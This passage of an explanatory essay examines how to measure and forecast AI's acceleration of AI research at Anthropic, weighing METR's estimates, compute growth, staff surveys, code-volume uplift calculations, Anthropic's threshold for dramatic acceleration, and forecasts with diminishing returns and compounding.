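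A more basic weakness is that the argument infers the growth in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, instead of measuring it. You's estimate that Anthropic's total spending grows fourfold a year doesn't show how much of that spending went to experiments. Fast growth alone also isn't enough to explain an acceleration. If compute for experiments had been growing fourfold a year all along, the formula would predict that the pace rose by a factor of 4^0.45, or 87%, every year, but METR's comparison treats the pace before October 2025 as steady.

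The likely reason for the difference is that improvements get harder to find, which Greenblatt deliberately left out of the formula. A company may need substantial growth in compute just to keep the same pace, and only growth beyond that would speed it up. Testing Tadepalli's explanation would require knowing whether compute for experiments grew faster after October 2025 than before. The objection shows that compute could account for a large part of METR's 80%, but the 44% is an illustration of how large, not an estimate from Anthropic's records.

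### Confounder or mediator

Suppose Anthropic did buy much more compute for experiments. The company's reason for buying it determines whether an analyst should subtract the compute's effect from the effect attributed to AI.

If Anthropic would have bought the compute anyway, perhaps because investors had supplied the money, then compute is a rival cause that grew at the same time as AI use. Ignoring its contribution would credit AI with progress that the compute caused. But if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then compute is a mediator, like the debugging time that an AI coding tool saves. Subtracting its contribution would remove part of AI's effect.

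Tadepalli's argument is about the second case, because the extra compute in the model is a response to AI. So METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% can both be right, as answers to different questions. The table uses Tadepalli's figures to show what would happen to a doubled pace.

| Situation | Pace, compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI assistance and the extra compute | 2.00 |
| Anthropic never had AI assistance, so never bought the extra compute | 1.15 |
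| Anthropic loses AI assistance but keeps the extra compute | 1.47 |
| Anthropic keeps AI assistance but loses the extra compute | 1.56 |

Readers should compare the first two rows, which include the compute in AI's effect, to estimate how much AI has contributed to its own development. They should compare the first and third to estimate what would happen if Anthropic's AI systems were switched off tomorrow, because the data centres would still be there. The last row matters to a government considering limits on compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that the result favours such limits.

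The categories are hard to separate in practice. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments fund more compute. If AI helped make the models better, then some of the compute Anthropic bought for ordinary commercial reasons is also partly an effect of AI. Estimating how much would require knowing what Anthropic would have earned with worse models.

Budget records could narrow the range, especially if they showed when managers raised the compute budget for experiments and what reasons they gave. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. The compute figures would help if they separated experiments from training and customer use and went back to 2024. Without that baseline, they could show how much compute researchers use now but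 not whether that use had started growing faster.

### A randomised comparison of two models

Random assignment can supply the missing comparison group for a single task, if not for a whole company. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud describe a pilot in which they randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. (The program fine-tuned an AI model, meaning that it gave the model some further training.)

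People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. In METR's earlier trial, developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. That couldn't happen here, because everyone had AI and did the same task.

The pilot measures the advantage of the newer model over the older one, so it doesn't show what either adds compared with no AI. It also covers only one task with a clear measure of success, whereas a researcher at a company has to choose what to work on, compete with colleagues for compute and decide what the results mean. The 1.8 is close to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, but they measure different things, so the agreement isn't evidence for either.

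### Finished tasks and training loss

A company can also record the share of research tasks that its AI agents finish without help. Suppose that share rises from 25% in March to 50% in October, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

These percentages describe tasks that people chose to give to an agent. If researchers learned over those seven months which tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. But if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, the rate would understate the improvement. Testing every new model on the same set of tasks would remove both problems, though those tasks might become less like current research over time.

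The overall success rate also depends on the mix of work. Suppose a team uses agents only to monitor training runs, where they succeed 80% of the time, and to write code, where they succeed 20% of the time. If monitoring goes from 20% of the tasks to 50%, the overall success rate rises from 32% to 50%, even though the agents got no better at either kind of work.

A completion rate is also hard to convert into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. An agent might finish half the tasks but save little time, because someone has to check its work and the unfinished tasks hold up the project. Or it might do jobs that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

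Pretraining loss is closer to a measure of results. It shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better.

Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so if compute grows steadily, the loss should fall more and more slowly. If a company's loss began to fall faster instead, that would be good evidence that something had changed, such as better methods, better data or much faster growth in compute. But the loss alone couldn't show which of these was the cause, or how much AI contributed to it.

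The change of pace also wouldn't be comparable with Anthropic's 1.9. A model's loss and its score on a capability index have different scales, so a threefold change of pace on one needn't mean a threefold change on the other. Loss on one kind of text may also fall faster than general ability improves if the company trains its models on more text like it. This would be another interrupted time series from one company, and it would be just as hard to tell how much of the change AI caused.

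### What staff think AI does for them

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI increases their productivity. In its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, Anthropic reported that staff estimated AI made them about four times as productive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates the survey to April 2026 and describes the figure as a geometric mean, an average in which answers of 2 and 8 give 4.

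Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for not explaining what the question was or how seriously people had considered it. A fourfold uplift could mean any of these:

- Anthropic would get as much done without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- It would get as much done without AI if it had four times as many similar employees.
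- The work people did last week would have taken them four times as long without AI.

The first would be worth much more than the second, because four people can't always finish a job in a quarter of the time. The third can be true even if AI adds little, because speed and value can differ, as METR found in its survey of technical workers.

Companies sometimes instead report the share of work that AI does, which is even harder to convert into a speed-up. Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If writing code did not limit the pace of research, that share could approach 100% with little effect on the pace.

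With compute unchanged, the formula implies that an uplift of 4 would make software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better software and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought the true uplift, in the first sense, was about 1.55, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

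Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it had observed, or about fortyfold, whereas under Greenblatt's formula 5.3-fold is enough. So the same survey result could mean that Anthropic was far from doubling its pace or fairly close to it. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may have meant only that its survey answers were general impressions and not an exact measure of uplift. If so, the fourfold average is weak evidence in either direction.

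METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about this because of its sample size, question wording and limited choice of answers. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a mistake that would move the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points.

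METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release. It also objected that Anthropic had focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before that point.

The largest staff estimates come from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where Anthropic employees voted with emoji. Brinsa reports that their average answer in October 2026 was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their work about twelvefold. METR gave these polls little weight because people had hardly thought about their answers. The questions, the models and probably the respondents differed between the April and October polls, so the rise from fourfold to twelvefold does not show a trend.

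### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

These measurements matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

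The first condition depends on the baseline, because an unusually slow earlier period would make the threshold too easy to reach. The second depends on how the dispute about compute is resolved. The 36% that Tadepalli attributes to compute for experiments would not count towards it on a strict reading, but a looser reading would treat compute that Anthropic bought because of AI as an effect of AI.

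In August, Anthropic's public risk report said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. The private version that METR read expressed more uncertainty. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a threshold of 2 separates them.

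METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also found that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

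Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the US.

Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could meet the threshold before anyone had measured a twofold acceleration. The filing is evidence of what Anthropic thinks may happen soon, and Anthropic has seen the figures it redacted from METR's report. But the filing shouldn't be cited as a measurement of that acceleration or as independent confirmation of METR's estimate. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to advertise how fast it is improving and to disclose anything that might later look like a hidden risk. Both reasons would encourage it to mention the threshold even if it was unsure of meeting it.

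## From a measured speed-up to a forecast

Judging whether Anthropic has met its threshold requires a forecast as well as a measurement. Many forecasts of AI progress start from a productivity figure, and every step from that figure to a predicted rate of progress requires an assumption.

Suppose AI halves the time researchers need for a coding task, and coding used to fill half their working week. Suppose also that labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress.

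| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | Measured | 50% | The tasks are typical of the researchers' coding |
| Output per person | 1 ÷ 0.5 | 2× the code | They spend as many hours coding as before |
| Researcher uplift | 2^0.5 | 1.41× | The extra code is as useful as the old code, and the rest of the job goes no faster |
| Pace of software progress | 1.41^0.5 | 1.19× | Compute for experiments hasn't changed |
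| Research acceleration | (2/3 × 1.19) + 1/3 | 1.13× | Software supplies two thirds of AI progress, and training compute grows as before |
| Future pace | Extrapolated | 1.13× | The gain neither fades nor grows |

Halving the time for a coding task therefore makes AI progress only 13% faster. If AI also doubled the speed of everything else the researchers do, uplift would be 2 and the acceleration about 1.28. A productivity study measures only the quantities in the first row or two, and the forecaster has to supply the rest.

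### From eight times more code to researcher uplift

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this might imply about researcher uplift. Some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else that researchers produce, such as ideas and experimental designs. In the simplest version, a Cobb–Douglas function,

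**uplift = (growth in code)^(share of research time spent coding before AI)**

Assuming coding takes up half of research time, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Half is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. Uplift would be 2 if coding took up a third of research time and 4.3 if it took up 70%.

Code and other work may also be poor substitutes. A researcher with eight times as much code still has to decide what to test and interpret the results. Kwa allows for this by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value of 1 gives the Cobb–Douglas result, and lower values make extra code less useful by itself.

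| σ | Implied coding speed-up per hour | Implied share of time now spent coding | Uplift | Uplift if coding still takes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 | 3.66 |

The fourth column, Kwa's estimate, hardly changes. If extra code were of little use by itself, sensible researchers would spend less time coding and more on whatever was slowing them down. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding far more than eight times faster. Kwa finds a speed-up above 23-fold implausible and so rules out values of σ below 0.5.

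The last column uses the same function but drops the assumption that researchers divide their time in the best way for research. If they still spend half their time coding, perhaps because they enjoy it, uplift could range from 1.34 to 3.66. Kwa calls the assumption about time "somewhat dubious". Anthropic could test it by recording how much time its researchers spend coding. Demirer and colleagues fitted a similar function to autocomplete on GitHub and got a σ of only 0.25, though for different inputs.

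### Longer code, and code nobody needed

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's first trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without AI, and their pull requests added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa divides by a rough central value of 1.83, which cuts the growth in code from 8-fold to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1.

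Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Output per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 and 8 times. AI-written code would have had to become much wordier over those months to explain the later growth. That is possible, because researchers who no longer have time to read their code won't trim it.

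People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Such code must be worth something to the people who spend time on it, but a job that takes one hour with AI and would have taken 25 hours by hand may be worth only one hour of ordinary coding.

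AI may also speed up routine code more than code where mistakes matter more. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66 after correcting for this alone, and 1.84 to 2.08 after also correcting for wordiness. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but fairly modest discounts would lower it a good deal. For example, if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it adds nothing, eight times as much code amounts to only 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift is 1.6.

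Some evidence suggests that code has grown faster than research at another company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports lines of code and experiments separately. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), Grendel1209, a user of the forum LessWrong, reads the charts as showing about eight times more code per contributor while experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. The number of experiments doesn't measure progress either, since researchers short of compute might run fewer and choose them better. But the gap between the two is a reason not to treat lines of code as a measure of research. Another is that software releases have risen much less than code on GitHub.

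Kwa converts uplift into the pace of progress using Greenblatt's formula for Redwood Research, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. If software supplies two thirds of overall progress, that makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. With an uplift of 1.6, it would be about 1.2 times as fast.

### From doubled progress to labour uplift

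Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it caused the doubling that METR estimated.

Since training compute didn't grow faster than before, software progress must have more than doubled to double the total. If software previously accounted for two thirds of progress, it must now advance 2.5 times as fast, because (2/3 × 2.5) + 1/3 = 2. If it accounted for half, it must advance three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

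Software progress depends in turn on labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and AI adds only labour, then

**pace of software progress = uplift^½, so uplift = (pace of software progress)²**

A pace of 2–3 therefore implies an uplift of 4–9. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because improvements get harder to find as research speeds up, but stresses that much higher or lower values are plausible.

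Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Anthropic staff reported a similar figure, about 12, but it comes from the Slack emoji polls, so it adds little support.

Squaring the pace to estimate uplift assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its previous trend. If Anthropic instead increased that compute in step with uplift, as Tadepalli argues it had strong reason to, a pace of 2–3 implies an uplift of only 2–3.

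### How errors shrink and grow

Suppose a survey estimate of uplift is 4 when the true value is 2. With an exponent of one half, a forecaster will estimate the pace of software progress as 2 instead of 1.41, so a 100% error in uplift becomes a 41% error in pace. Using the same formula to infer uplift from the pace of progress magnifies errors instead.

| Pace of software progress | Implied uplift |
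|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 |

If the true pace of software progress is 1.3 and someone measures it as 2, they will estimate an uplift of 4 instead of 1.7. METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3. If software supplies two thirds of progress, that range corresponds to software paces of 1.45 to 4 and uplifts of 2.1 to 16. Both an uplift of 10 and Kwa's 2.5 fall within that uplift range.

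The exponent is also uncertain. Across Greenblatt's range for labour, 0.3 to 0.7, a doubled pace of software progress would imply an uplift between 2.7 and 10, and an uplift of 4 would multiply the pace by 1.5 to 2.6.

Cotra's 10 is derived from the doubling in progress, so it isn't a second piece of evidence for that doubling. Squaring the pace to get uplift, then taking the square root to get a pace, gives a forecaster no new information. An independent estimate of uplift would be more useful. Kwa's is independent of the benchmarks, but it covers only help with coding and describes Anthropic as it was several months earlier.

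### Diminishing returns

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so a faster pace also uses them up faster. Suppose each doubling of a company's software efficiency makes the next doubling take twice as much research effort, labour and compute combined. A company that doubles its effort every year then doubles its efficiency every year.

Suppose AI doubles the company's research effort overnight. The pace jumps to two doublings a year. If AI's help never increases after that, effort grows at its old rate, but improvements get harder to find more quickly than before, so the pace falls back towards one doubling a year. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two show what happens if AI's help keeps growing.

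| AI's help after the jump | Pace at the start | After one year | After two years | Doublings gained in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 2.8 |
| Grows just enough to hold the pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grows enough to double the pace every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8.7 |

Without AI, the company would have gained two doublings in those two years. An evaluator who measured the pace at the start would get the same result in all three cases, even though the company gains three times as many doublings in the last case as in the first.

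A forecast that progress will stay twice as fast is less cautious than it may sound, because in this example it requires AI's contribution to research effort to rise from twofold to fourfold within a year. If AI adds only labour, uplift has to rise from 4 to 16. This is why Cotra thinks uplift must already be higher than it was when the acceleration began.

### Extrapolating from a few good months

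Forecasts are riskiest when they extrapolate from the first months after a new tool or model arrives. Novelty effects and activity bias are largest then, and a better model may have caused only a one-time jump in benchmark scores.

Converting growth over a short period into an annual rate makes the problem worse. Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue once tripled in three months, which is an annualised rate of 81 times because 3⁴ = 81. To grow that much in a year, revenue would have to triple three more times in a row, which Todd considers unlikely because there isn't enough compute to serve the customers.

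Anthropic's benchmark scores also cover a short period. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise followed the old trend. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against this, but they add only a few months of data.

Forecasts of full automation depend on a similar extrapolation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, asked when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder", meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In their simplest model, the part of coding uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

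**months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median values in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. With these values, reaching the target would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If present uplift were 4, the average in Anthropic's staff survey, the date would be September 2027. If present uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest value compatible with METR's second trial, the date would be spring 2030.

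The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues think staff probably overestimate uplift, but that this matters less for the trend unless the bias has grown. That is true if staff always exaggerate the gain above 1 by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate their whole speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did by a factor of 1.49. Dividing both survey figures by 1.49 gives 0.84 and 2.7, so AI would have been slowing staff down at the start, and the formula would have no doubling time to extrapolate.

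### The case for compounding

AI might help to build better versions of itself far faster than most tools do. If AI speeds up research, better models arrive sooner, and those models speed up research further. Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research labour, and how much harder it makes the next improvement. In the example with diminishing returns, each doubling of software efficiency makes the next take twice the effort. With compute fixed and an exponent of one half on labour, doubling effort takes four times the labour. Progress will keep accelerating without more chips if each doubling of efficiency raises effective labour more than fourfold, and will slow down if the increase is less than fourfold.

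In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses Anthropic's experience to assess such a loop. Effective research labour seems to have grown much more than Davidson expected from about two years of progress on the capability index, so better models may add labour quickly. The doubled pace is also evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson sees a strong case for expecting full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate one for expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

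Forecasters who expected little acceleration have also been wrong recently. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment implies AI has caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. This suggests that their model understated the loop, unless the new estimate is too high.

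The revised forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" depend heavily on the choice of method. The term means an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Full model with compounding, matched to the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

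The full model's date moves later when Lifland and colleagues also require it to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026. Its date is the earliest partly because of compounding and partly because the model tends to start from a higher estimate of AI's present research ability. A forecast of early arrival doesn't have to depend on compounding. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) thinks superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even with no further acceleration.

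More compute would also speed up research. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research input would be about five times as large. Diminishing returns would offset some of that growth.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though METR's analysis of several bottlenecks is redacted. A quick return to the old pace seems unlikely while AI models keep improving, because uplift should keep growing too. But the year of data fits anything from a 1.3-fold to a threefold acceleration, so we can't tell from it whether the faster pace is steady or still rising.

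### Which way each distortion moves a forecast

The directions below assume that a forecaster takes the figure at face value.

| Distortion | Forecast of AI progress | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| More productive people adopt AI first | Too fast | Their output before adoption, or a trial with random access |
| People adopt AI at the start of a busy period | Too fast | A similar jump when people adopt a tool without AI |
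| Novelty | Too fast | A smaller gain among the same people six months later |
| People who rely on AI avoid trials, or hold back tasks | Too slow | The number and length of the missing tasks |
| The comparison group also uses AI | Too slow | Usage records for the comparison group |
| Workers report speed when asked about value | Too fast | Estimates and measured results for the same work |
| AI writes longer or less useful code | Too fast | Blind review of a random sample of old and new code |
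| Other work limits research | Too fast | Time-use records, and finished results per researcher |
| AI gets credit for compute that the company would have bought anyway | Too fast | Budgets for experiments from before and after the acceleration |
| The baseline period was unusually slow | Too fast | A longer history, measured on several benchmarks |
| A new model causes a single jump | Too fast | A return to the old trend among later models |
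| The forecast leaves out diminishing returns | Too fast | More research effort needed for each equal gain |
| The forecast leaves out compounding | Too slow | A pace that keeps rising although compute grows no faster |
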